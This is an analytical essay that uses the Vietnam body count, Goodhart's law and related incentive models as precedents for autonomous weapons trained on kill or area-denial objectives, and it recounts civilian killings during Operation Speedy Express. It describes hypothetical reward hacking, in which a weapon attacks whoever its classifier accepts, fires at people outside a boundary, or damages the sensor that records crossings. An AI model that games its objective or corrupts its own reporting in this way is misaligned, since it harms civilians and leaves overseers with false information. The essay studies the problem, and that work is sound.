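# Body counts and other military metrics as precedents for autonomous weapons that game their objectives

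## Body counts, Goodhart's law and the objectives given to weapons

A body count is the number of enemy dead that a military unit reports. During the Vietnam War, American commanders used it, along with many other statistics, to judge whether they were winning and how well each unit was fighting. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, put enemy deaths at more than 60,000 a year in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* and called them the one thing "demonstrably going for us". But he wrote that pacification, the effort to bring South Vietnam's villages under its government's control, had "if anything gone backward". The enemy's regional and guerrilla forces were larger than two years before, fewer roads and railways were open, and the enemy held almost all of the countryside at night.

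Other armed forces have rewarded other numbers, such as flights flown or targets struck, and have often raised them in ways that violated the laws of war or undermined their own strategy. Engineers can now give such a number directly to a weapon, as an instruction or as the score used to train it. What the human record predicts for weapons told to kill enemies or keep an area empty depends partly on how closely a machine pursuing a score resembles a soldier pursuing one, and the two differ in some ways.

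### Why armies count

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could track their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, lists the measures available to them as troops ashore, ground under Allied control, and lines on the plan that units had crossed. Even when the advance stalled in July, they could count the hedgerows they had taken. Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground for a week meant little if the enemy came back the next week.

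Operation Attleboro, fought north-west of Saigon from September to November 1966, shows the difficulty. Twenty-one American and South Vietnamese infantry battalions took part, aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, and American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a communist division. The general in charge was very satisfied. After the first week of November, however, the enemy had declined to fight and moved closer to bases in Cambodia, and when the American units left, the Vietcong (the southern communist insurgents) returned. According to Daddis, the operation did not weaken their political hold on the villages.

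The US military counted enemy dead in Vietnam because its strategy was attrition, which means destroying enemy forces faster than they can be replaced. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy's losses would exceed what it could sustain. *In Retrospect*, the 1995 memoir by former defense secretary Robert McNamara with Brian VanDeMark, defends the counting on this ground. With no front line to follow, McNamara looked for other measures of success or failure, including captives, captured weapons, traffic on the enemy's supply route and bodies. The memoir concedes that some things can't be measured, "but things you can count, you ought to count", and it includes deaths among the things to count in a war of attrition.

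The defence has some force, but attrition works only if losses exceed replacements, and a body count measures only losses. The Americans knew far less about enemy recruitment than about enemy deaths. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975), a collection of studies by a Pentagon analysis office, reports that units counted 55,524 enemy dead in 1966, while the enemy's combat units grew by an estimated 20,600 men, to about 113,000.

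Officials drew opposite conclusions from the figures. A prognosis from the end of 1966, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume IV, Vietnam, 1966*, cited kill ratios (reported enemy dead divided by own dead) as one sign that the enemy was already losing strength faster than he could rebuild it. In the spring of 1967, Westmoreland thought he had reached this crossover point. The CIA disagreed, and McNamara and VanDeMark accept that it was right.

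Air forces count for similar reasons, usually in sorties. A sortie is one flight by one military aircraft on a mission. Attack sorties over North Vietnam tripled in under a year, from about 4,000 a month to 12,000. McNamara told the president that the last 1,000 a month against supply routes, and probably the last 5,000, no longer had a significant effect on the war.

The body count was one of many measures the army used in Vietnam, and Daddis wrote largely to correct the belief that it was the only one. Westmoreland's headquarters also issued monthly reports on road security, hamlet defences, weapons losses and much else. Its failure, in Daddis's account, was that few people connected these figures to a strategy or looked for trends in them. Armies had also used casualties as their main measure before Vietnam, at Verdun in 1916.

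### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known statement of what goes wrong when numbers are rewarded comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped show in 1970 that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone seemed enough to steer the money supply. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the rule change, which freed banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. He saw the same thing abroad, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central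 bank had chosen as its indicator.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this observation into a joke in a footnote. Two wordings of it are in circulation. In the stronger one, given in the memoir, a regularity that a government relies on for control "will collapse". Goodhart (2006) gives the milder and more common one, in which a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", so some measures may survive.

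*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned web page in Goodhart's first person, calls the original remark a "throwaway line" with only limited evidence behind it. The page contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their behaviour when a policy changes, so statistics gathered under the old policy mislead. It adds that an authority that has set a target wants to show success, and may overlook manipulation by the people it supervises. By the same reasoning, a military headquarters that needs high body counts has little incentive to check them.

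The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them.

In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He described these as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the activity it measures. Police forces under pressure to solve more crimes provide an example of each. Some distorted the statistic by not recording complaints until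 they had solved them. Some also undermined justice by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed.

Campbell's last example is the body count. In his account, the military introduced it as a reform, to replace wildly inflated estimates of enemy losses with cautious, checkable counts. Commanders then began to grade battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell explains the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, as the work of a lieutenant collecting bodies for the weekly report. This explanation goes further than his evidence, since he describes his examples as mostly anecdotal and offers nothing on the lieutenant's motives.

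Goodhart's remark concerns a statistical relation that a government uses for control, and the relation can fail without anyone cheating. Strathern's version extends to any measure, but only Campbell's includes harm to the thing being measured, which in war may mean killing the wrong people. The idea they share is often called the Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses its link to the real goal once people or machines are rewarded for the measure. Such a measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Later writers have developed formal variants of the law.

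Campbell mentions a common remedy, using several imperfect indicators together, and notes that at least one earlier author doubted it. Vietnam gives some support to that doubt, since Westmoreland's headquarters had many indicators.

### False reports, bent behaviour and wrong measures

Criticism of the body count often runs together three failures that call for different remedies.

A false report is a number that does not match what happened. Thayer reprints a list of reasons why body counts in Vietnam were unreliable. The enemy carried off many of their dead. Jungle and swamp hid others, sniper fire could make a search too dangerous, and artillery and bombers killed people where no patrol could reach. There was also strong pressure to exaggerate when a count made a battle look bad. Only this pressure would clearly inflate a count; most of the other reasons could make an honest count too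 low.

Captured enemy documents did not settle whether the official body count was accurate. Westmoreland's staff estimated from 70 of them that about 58,000 enemy were killed in 1966, slightly more than the official count. The Pentagon's analysts pointed out that the staff had counted losses from several months as losses from a single month. Their correction brought the estimate below the official count. Both estimates used the same documents, and nobody knew whether those documents were typical.

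When people change what they do in order to raise a number, the number may still be accurate. Campbell cites Soviet nail factories that made only the largest nails when planners set targets by weight, and only the smallest when they set targets by quantity. The factories' figures would still have been correct. The military equivalent is a unit that kills to raise its body count, whether or not the deaths serve the war. A kill zone, which American soldiers in Vietnam usually called a "free-fire zone", is an area in which soldiers treat anyone present as a target. It makes raising the count easier because the unit can report everyone who dies there as an enemy.

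A single act can involve both distorted behaviour and false reporting. Colombian soldiers killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, and these deaths became known as false-positive killings. The bodies were real, so a recount would not have exposed the deception. A better check is the kills-to-weapons ratio, which is the number of reported enemy dead divided by the number of weapons recovered. A high ratio suggests that many of the dead were not fighters. This ratio was central to the dispute over Operation Speedy Express, an American offensive in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969.

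Even an honest count of enemy soldiers killed may measure the wrong thing. Another study in the same Pentagon collection, which Thayer reprints in the volume on ground operations, examined who had chosen to fight in 56 firefights from 1966. In 47 of them the enemy had willingly stood and fought, and in 44 the enemy had surprised the Americans by timing, position or strength. In official reports on 77 operations, 62 per cent of the enemy losses that the analysts could classify came from fights the enemy had sought. That result is weaker than it looks, because the reports described only 38 per cent of all the losses well enough to use.

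If the finding is even roughly right, the enemy could reduce their losses by avoiding battle whenever those losses became too heavy. A high body count showed that they were willing to accept those losses, not that they were close to defeat. The analysts concluded that attrition could not succeed against an enemy with this choice unless American tactics changed.

A wrong measure would have misled Westmoreland even if no officer's career had depended on it, so the harm it does is not strictly a Goodhart effect. Whether a measure is wrong depends on the task. Daddis thinks the body count made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands but was little use for judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was free of insurgent influence.

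### Objectives given to weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. Read broadly, this definition includes landmines, which are more than a century old, and armed drones whose software searches for targets and determines when to fire. The two behave very differently when the objective is bad.

A mine follows a fixed rule and explodes when enough weight presses on it, whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it. This failure to distinguish between them is a grave fault, but it stays constant. Unlike people, a mine cannot change its behaviour in response to a count of mine explosions. It cannot move to a busier path, and earlier explosions do not make it better at causing more.

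An optimizing weapon contains software that searches among possible actions for those that score well. The search may happen in training, when an algorithm adjusts the software over many simulated engagements, or in the field, when the weapon compares plans before it acts. In both cases, the designers decide how actions are scored, and the search may produce behaviour they never considered.

The two objectives that matter most here are kill objectives and area-denial objectives. A kill objective is an instruction or training reward that scores a weapon by how many enemies or targets it destroys. An area-denial objective scores it by how few people or vehicles enter or stay in an area. Both are proxies, because commanders want enemies killed in the hope of winning and an area kept empty in the hope of protecting whatever lies behind it.

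Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies its stated objective but defeats the objective's purpose. A weapon with the objective of killing enemies might attack the people who are easiest to hit and whom its classifier will accept as enemies. A weapon with the objective of keeping people out of an area might shoot at people well outside the boundary, because some of them would otherwise have crossed it, or might damage the sensor that records crossings. In the first two cases the objective would distort the weapon's behaviour, while damaging the sensor would produce a false report. Neither requires the ambition or fear that motivated officers in Vietnam.

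The law of armed conflict applies to the people who use any of these weapons. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A tally of kills does not record who the dead were or what military advantage the attack gained, so a weapon scored on the tally alone gets the same score for an unlawful killing as for a lawful one.

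## Models of why a rewarded count goes wrong

A rewarded count can lose its link to the goal in several ways, some of which involve no dishonesty. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their models, a decision-maker wants to achieve a goal but can see only a measure of it, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. The military examples below are hypothetical unless they name a war.

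### Four ways a measure fails

Regressional failure arises because no measure is exact. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so a decision-maker who picks the highest scores also picks large errors. Suppose a headquarters ranks battalions by reported kills. The average battalion reports 10, and half of the variation between battalions comes from miscounting, with errors that follow a bell curve and average zero. The best estimate for a battalion that reports 30 is then 20 real kills. It is still probably better than average at killing, but by half as much as its report suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable. It is also the mildest, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that it seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician who knows how noisy the reports are can discount them.

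Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked its relation to the goal. That relation may have been a simplification that held only for ordinary values, or different forces may operate at the extremes. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as well. Villages might become safer when patrols kill a few insurgents a month nearby. If a headquarters noticed this and demanded ten times as many kills, troops might shell the villages and drive the survivors towards the insurgents. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

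In a causal failure, the decision-maker's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. An engineer who uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. In a war, traffic on a road is a fair sign that insurgents do not control it. If a headquarters sends its own trucks along the road to raise the traffic figure, the figure goes up but the road is no safer for anyone else. This can happen even when the headquarters understood how traffic and safety were originally related.

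Adversarial failure requires another actor with different goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill. Similarly, if an army pays for surrendered rifles, villagers may buy old ones to hand in. The Colombian soldiers behind the false-positive killings were also adversaries in this sense, although they belonged to the army that was counting. Insurgents who learn that their opponent judges a district by the number of attacks can also exploit that measure by staying quiet until the troops leave.

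These failures often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the problem to grow as the optimizer becomes more powerful, so they consider it especially important for AI.

### Hunting and guarding

The four variants largely leave out the work that people stop doing when they are rewarded for something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. In their model, an employer can measure the results of one task but not another, and the worker has limited effort to divide between them. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The more closely the tasks compete for effort, the smaller the bonus should be, and a fixed wage may be better than any bonus.

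Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art do not count toward it. The school can then begin cutting art without anyone deciding that it is worthless.

A hypothetical infantry company has 30 patrol days in a month. A day spent hunting insurgents yields 2 counted kills and 1 unit of security for the local population, while a day spent guarding villages yields no kills and 3 units of security. If the company hunts on *h* days, it produces 2*h* kills and 90 − 2*h* units of security. At 10 hunting days, it reports 20 kills and provides 70 units of security. If its commander then starts to reward kills and the company hunts on all 30 days, kills triple to 60 and security falls to 30 units, even though every report is true and every person killed is an insurgent.

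With these constant yields, the best plan for security would be never to hunt, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that guarding has diminishing returns. The first 10 guard days yield 3 units each, the next 10 yield 2 each, and the last 10 yield half a unit each. A company that never hunts now provides 55 units of security. Ten days of hunting raise the total to 60, but 20 days reduce it to 50 and 30 days to 30. A reward for kills helps at first because it moves the company off its least useful guard duty. A headquarters that checked at that stage would see kills and security rising together and might conclude that it had found a good measure.

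Diminishing returns to hunting would help less. If the enemy hid and the later hunting days produced one kill instead of two, or only a tenth of a kill on average, a company that cared only about kills would still hunt on all 30 days, because a day of guarding would yield none.

### Scores that inform and scores that motivate

Whether soldiers behave like this company depends on what they want. The management scholar Steven Kerr addressed this question in a 1975 article, which *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) takes as its starting point. American draftees in the Second World War served until it ended, so they had to win to get home. Draftees in Vietnam served one-year tours and then went home whether or not the war was going well. Officers whose careers depended on the body count had a further reason to care about something other than victory.

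Kerr bases his contrast on incentives and does not measure how soldiers fought. He also does not consider that one rifleman's effort has almost no effect on when a world war ends. A soldier who wanted only to go home would therefore have had good reason in either war to avoid danger and let others fight.

In Blanken and Lepore's model, the political and military leadership cannot observe the enemy's strength, its own forces' actions or how much those forces have achieved. It sees only a score. The forces always use all their resources, but they differ in what they use them for. Goal-driven forces pursue what the leadership really wants and ignore the score, while score-driven forces pursue the score.

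In the worked example, the enemy is either weak or strong. The forces know which it is and can attack directly or indirectly. The leadership will end the war only when it is sure of a result worth at least 10. The table gives the value of each outcome and three possible ways to score it, each with a descriptive label.

| Enemy and attack | Real value | Right-attack score | Revealing score | Mixed score |
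|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy, direct attack | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak enemy, indirect attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong enemy, direct attack | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong enemy, indirect attack | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the right-attack score, score-driven forces always choose the attack that suits the enemy. But the score is always 1, so the leadership cannot distinguish a result worth 20 from one worth 5 and may continue a war it has already won. Under the revealing score, the forces attack a weak enemy indirectly and a strong one directly, which is the worse choice in both cases. The leadership can still work out what happened, because a score of 1 occurs only with a weak enemy and a score of 2 only with a strong one.

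The mixed score leads the forces to attack a weak enemy directly, and the leadership can tell from the resulting score of 2 that it has won. Against a strong enemy, both attacks score 1, so the forces have no reason to prefer the better one. A measure can therefore be excellent for finding out how a war is going but terrible to reward, or the reverse.

In the model, a leadership that has score-driven forces but thinks they might be goal-driven will invest too much in making the score informative and too little in making it a good incentive. It will also overestimate how much security a given score indicates. Suppose 500 reported kills would mean 80 units of security if the troops were pursuing security, but 40 if they were pursuing kills. A leadership that considered the two equally likely would expect 60 units and get 40.

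The second result depends on the assumption that the leadership learns nothing about its troops from the score. A real headquarters might doubt an implausibly high count, although one that needed good news might prefer not to.

Blanken and Lepore identify the American forces of the Second World War as goal-driven and those in Vietnam as score-driven. They use the wars to illustrate their model rather than test it, and the two wars differed in many ways besides the soldiers' incentives. "Aligned" in the model means serving whatever the leadership wants, so a well-aligned force may still do something unlawful. One of their exemplary commanders from the Second World War is General Curtis LeMay, who directed the fire-bombing of 63 Japanese cities, which by their figures killed half a million civilians.

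### Hackable rewards

A machine has no tour of duty to finish, but the formal definition of reward hacking does not require one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, one for the true goal and one for the proxy. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

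J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, changing from one policy to the other improves the proxy score but worsens the true result. The infantry company's move from 10 to 30 hunting days fits this definition, whether an ambitious captain or a computer program makes the change.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no gain in points can leave the house less clean. If it earns a point only for the attic, it will clean the attic rather than the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two clean. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but the designer has to know how the omitted parts compare with the rest. The designer of a weapon would have to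 know how the value of a kill compares with the harm done by an unlawful attack or a destroyed village.

Harmless omissions are rare. If a system may choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a system can shift those frequencies slightly in almost any direction. Unless one of these conditions holds, some shift raises one reward and lowers the other. If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least one useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists. A designer could in principle use this by permitting a weapon only a few behaviours, though the theorem does not establish that a kill count would be safe for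 any particular list.

An earlier result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), which Skalse and colleagues summarize, shows that optimizing a proxy that leaves out part of the goal can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, so it fits the company's second month better than its first.

The definition is deliberately strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if any harmful improvement in its score exists, even one that training would never find. Almost every proxy is hackable by this standard, so we learn little about how dangerous a kill objective is by calling it hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition based on a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward under the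 reference policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than that policy did. In a traffic simulation, the reference policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one. For an autonomous weapon, a natural reference would be how trained soldiers carry out the same mission. The choice of reference matters because almost any machine would look acceptable compared with a careless unit.

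### The size of the effect

Models can show that a rewarded count may go wrong, and sometimes that it must, but none shows how much damage this does in a real war. The numbers in the patrol example are invented, and no headquarters can replace them with real ones because none has a unit for measuring security.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak, and choosing higher scores keeps giving better results. If very large errors are common enough, higher scores at the top of the range go with worse results. The paper proves this for errors whose distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, so extreme errors are more common than extreme successes.

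A headquarters would need to know which kind of error its reports contain. Small miscounts by many patrols might resemble the harmless case, and a few units inventing hundreds of bodies might resemble the harmful one. A check on ordinary reports could easily miss the difference, which lies in rare, extreme reports. A reward that could go wrong may not do so in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 tests by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Judging how bad the problem gets therefore requires records of what armies and machines have done.

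### Remedies and their costs

Troops cannot game a measure they do not know. Manheim recommends keeping a measure secret when people understand the real goal and headquarters can collect the data without alerting them. People gradually work out the measure by noticing who gets rewarded, and officials who also benefit from good results may reveal it. Secret measures therefore work best when used once and then replaced, like examination questions. Secrecy offers less protection with a trained weapon, because the score shapes the weapon's software even if no one discloses the measure.

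Headquarters could instead choose the measure after an operation, or settle in advance what it will count and decide later how much each item matters. A unit that had inflated one figure might then find it worthless. But the unit would have to wait to learn how well it had done, and might reasonably think the choice unfair. The officer choosing the measure could also pick one that favours a friend. Manheim would leave only part of the measure open and have someone not directly involved decide it.

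Drawing the weights by lot would remove that officer's discretion and reduce the gains from gaming. But a random draw could give more weight to results that matter less. If it favoured captured rifles over safe villages one month, a unit that had protected its villages well would lose out, and troops who see rewards go to the wrong people may stop trying to earn them.

Using several measures at once addresses the multitask problem more directly. If the infantry company also received credit for preventing attacks on villages, guard duty would be rewarded too. But each new measure creates new ways to game the system, and a long list can leave people unsure what to concentrate on. Manheim adds that several measures give no protection if people can cheat on all of them in the same way, as students might on tests in different subjects. A battalion that reports its own kills and captured weapons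 could inflate both counts.

Another option is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. A company that needed 20 kills to satisfy its commander could return to guarding once it had them. But a company with 15 kills near the end of the month would face much the same pressure as before. Limits can also become targets. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours, which airlines came to treat as the number of hours to schedule. He also allows that sometimes the best solution is to stop measuring.

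### Guns on merchant ships

There is no general method for choosing a military measure. In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, Watts examines historical attempts to find one and concludes that the choice will always involve substantial subjectivity. Some choices have still worked well, including several by operations researchers, the scientists who analysed combat data for commanders in the Second World War.

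One of their studies concerned aircraft searching for German submarines. In one region, most sightings were close to shore, which could have persuaded an operations officer to send even more aircraft there. But three-quarters of the flying was already in the zone nearest the coast, and when the researchers divided sightings by hours flown, they found that an hour there produced only a tenth as many sightings as an hour in the outermost zone. When commanders moved some of the flying outwards, submarine crews there became more cautious and the sighting rate fell, but it remained about three times the inshore rate. The enemy's response had reduced the advantage of flying farther out without eliminating it, so the new measure still led to a better use of the aircraft.

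The study of anti-aircraft guns began with a dispute over whether guns on merchant ships were worth their cost. Early in the war, air attacks had seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the authorities had put guns and crews on some of them. The guns shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Other units needed guns too, so arming merchant ships seemed not to be worth the cost.

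But the guns were there to protect the ships, so the researchers compared ships that fired on their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. When the guns were firing, bombers were considerably less accurate in low-level attacks, and the ships were more likely to escape. The same was true in dive-bombing attacks. The researchers concluded that the guns had more than paid for themselves, because they cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half.

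Some of the ships that did not fire may have been caught by surprise, which could have made them easier to hit even if guns were useless. Part of the benefit that the researchers attributed to gunfire may therefore have come from early warning. Still, the change of measure corrected a clear mistake, since a gunner can save a ship by making a pilot turn away or aim badly without hitting the aircraft.

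*Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, a later operations-research paper, argues that cost per enemy kill can mislead when the parts of a defence system affect one another, because one part may be valuable for what it allows another to do. The measure can be reasonable for comparing weapons that work independently.

Ship losses were also a safer measure than aircraft shot down. A sunk ship is hard to hide, and the researchers used the losses to decide where to put guns, not to reward gunners. If crews had received a bonus for each aircraft destroyed, they might have held their fire until a bomber was close enough to hit, and by then it could have dropped its bombs.

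The same standard led to the opposite verdict on anti-torpedo nets. About 590 merchant ships had received them, and submarines torpedoed ten ships whose nets were in use. The researchers estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships and their cargoes, though this figure was rough because it rested on so few cases. Fitting the nets had cost about twice the value of those ships and cargoes, even before maintenance, so the researchers advised against installing more.

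## The American body count in Vietnam: records, inquiries and surveys

The US Army used the body count in Vietnam both to follow the war and to judge the officers who reported it, whereas ship losses were used only to decide where to place guns. Headquarters records, soldiers' letters, an inspector general's inquiry and two surveys of officers give some idea of how this affected the count and the people living where units collected it.

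### The crossover point

In February 1966, Westmoreland flew to Honolulu, where McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, gave him his goals for the year. Daddis lists several, including bringing more of the population into secure areas, denying the Vietcong more of their bases, and wearing down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could bring in fresh troops. Westmoreland thought this attrition had to come before any major effort at pacification.

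That rate is the crossover point. In any month, the enemy's strength changed by

men recruited in the South + men sent from the North − men lost,

and beyond the crossover point the result is negative. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes the hope behind it. If the communist forces shrank until they obviously had no chance of winning, they might give up. Westmoreland therefore needed to know their losses. Phillip Davidson, who became his chief of intelligence in 1967, later wrote: "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

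Thayer's figures for 1966 suggest how far off the crossover was. They show about 55,500 enemy dead, but also some 20,600 more men in the enemy's combat units. If both figures were right and all the dead came from those units, the enemy had added about 76,000 men, and the Americans and their allies would have had to kill over a third more to keep the units from growing. This estimate is rough, because some of the dead were probably guerrillas from outside the combat units. It also assumes that the enemy's additions were fixed, but Hanoi could respond to heavier losses by sending more men.

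### From the platoon to Saigon

Whoever held the battlefield after the fighting made the first count. Platoons and companies reported their numbers, battalions and brigades added them up, and divisions sent their totals to higher headquarters. One veteran who had worked in this chain testified at hearings that Representative Ronald Dellums chaired in 1971. In the transcript that Displaced Films published, he says he passed on reports once a day and knew of many cases of inflated counts.

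Westmoreland's headquarters then added 28 men to its estimate of enemy losses for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967, on the assumption that this many others had left the battlefield with wounds that would kill or permanently disable them. At the later rate, a unit that reported 100 imaginary or civilian bodies could raise the estimate by 135.

Hardly anyone in the chain of command who could check the body count was indifferent to the result. A company commander could look at the bodies, but he answered to a battalion commander whose own total rose with his. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, commanded a battalion in Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* reprints his account of callers asking for the body count after a battle. When he said he did not know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them, which falsified the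 statistics but did not kill anyone.

Officers had reason to report high body counts, because low ones hurt their chances of promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Rural construction and support for the government took much longer to develop. A commander who wanted results to show at his next evaluation could pursue the enemy aggressively and leave pacification to his successor.

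Guernica's *Anything That Moves* lists rest passes, medals, extra food, extra beer and light duty at base camp as rewards for enlisted men. It also quotes an officer of the 9th Infantry Division who kept a patrol out because he expected trouble if he returned without a body or a prisoner. At Vietnam Veterans Against the War's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971), a former soldier described a bounty his unit posted after a long spell without kills. Many of these witnesses opposed the war, and they were not a random sample, so their testimony cannot establish how common bounties were.

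Measures other than the body count also changed how units operated. In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, the vessels left places where they were more likely to find insurgents and moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly. They may have raised their totals this way without reporting any false searches.

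### Operation Speedy Express

Nearly 6 million people lived in the Mekong Delta, where much of South Vietnam's rice grew and the Vietcong were strong. State Department officials feared that a large American force could not fight there without killing many civilians. In December 1968, with peace talks under way in Paris, the 9th Infantry Division began an offensive in the delta called Operation Speedy Express. Helicopter gunships and B-52 bombers supported the offensive, which lasted until the end of May 1969. Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division until April.

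The journalist Nick Turse reconstructed the operation for Type Investigations (2008) from forgotten Army files, private papers and interviews. The Army reported 267 American deaths and claimed 10,899 enemy dead, a kill ratio of about 41. The division captured 748 weapons, so the ratio of claimed kills to weapons was nearly 15. In March 1969 the division reported a kill ratio of 76, compared with a historical American average of 10.

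A division's kill ratio can rise because it is fighting better or because it is killing people who cannot shoot back. The number of weapons recovered is the best simple clue to which happened. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, Army officials attributed the small number recovered in that operation to swampy ground, the character of the fighting, and the many engagements that took place at night or involved aircraft. These are reasonable points. A helicopter crew cannot easily search a flooded field, and some of the people the Americans counted as enemy forces, such as porters and political officials, may have carried no weapon.

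But the terrain does not easily explain the differences within the division. Major Edwin Deagle, who served in it, analysed its statistics and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 per cent of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. This suggests that units could recover weapons in the delta. It does not prove that the other battalions were killing civilians, because this one may have met better-armed enemies or searched more carefully.

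A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" offered another explanation. In May 1970 he sent Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, a ten-page letter about the division, and he later wrote to two other generals. He wrote that soldiers had to hand in any weapon they reported, so they claimed that bullets had destroyed the weapons or that the weapons had fallen into a canal or paddy, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty.

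He knew of no direct order to shoot civilians. In his account, commanders demanded bodies and the troops found ways to supply them. They shot anyone who ran, and helicopters hovered over men in the fields until the men were frightened enough to run. Snipers killed farmers from long range. Commanders excused attacks on villages by calling the area a free-fire zone.

One of his stories concerns a rule that was supposed to protect civilians. An artillery observer refused to fire into a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander then declared that the company was in contact with the enemy, and the observer fired. The sergeant was present and wrote that there had been no contact. The rule remained in force, but the commander could invoke its exception by making a false report.

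Other witnesses described similar pressure. William Taylor, then a major, recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, when the door gunner fired at people in a rice paddy. Hunt said they had killed two Vietcong and reported the kills. Taylor had seen no weapons, and nobody had fired at the helicopter, so he asked Hunt how he knew. Hunt answered that they were wearing black pyjamas. Taylor said he thought farm workers wore those, and Hunt replied that around there only the Vietcong did. Jeffrey Record, an adviser in the delta, watched gunships kill a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending them. He later wrote that the official body count included both the boys and the buffalo.

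David Hackworth, who took command of one of the division's battalions in January 1969, wrote in his memoir that many civilians died because Ewell and Hunt wanted the highest body count in the country. He had a personal stake in the matter, since he commanded the sergeant's battalion and the letters refer to him. Some civilian deaths did not result from the demand for bodies. Deagle remembered an inexperienced lieutenant who had lost his company commander in an ambush and called in helicopters with imprecise instructions. Their rockets hit a town and killed about 145 civilians.

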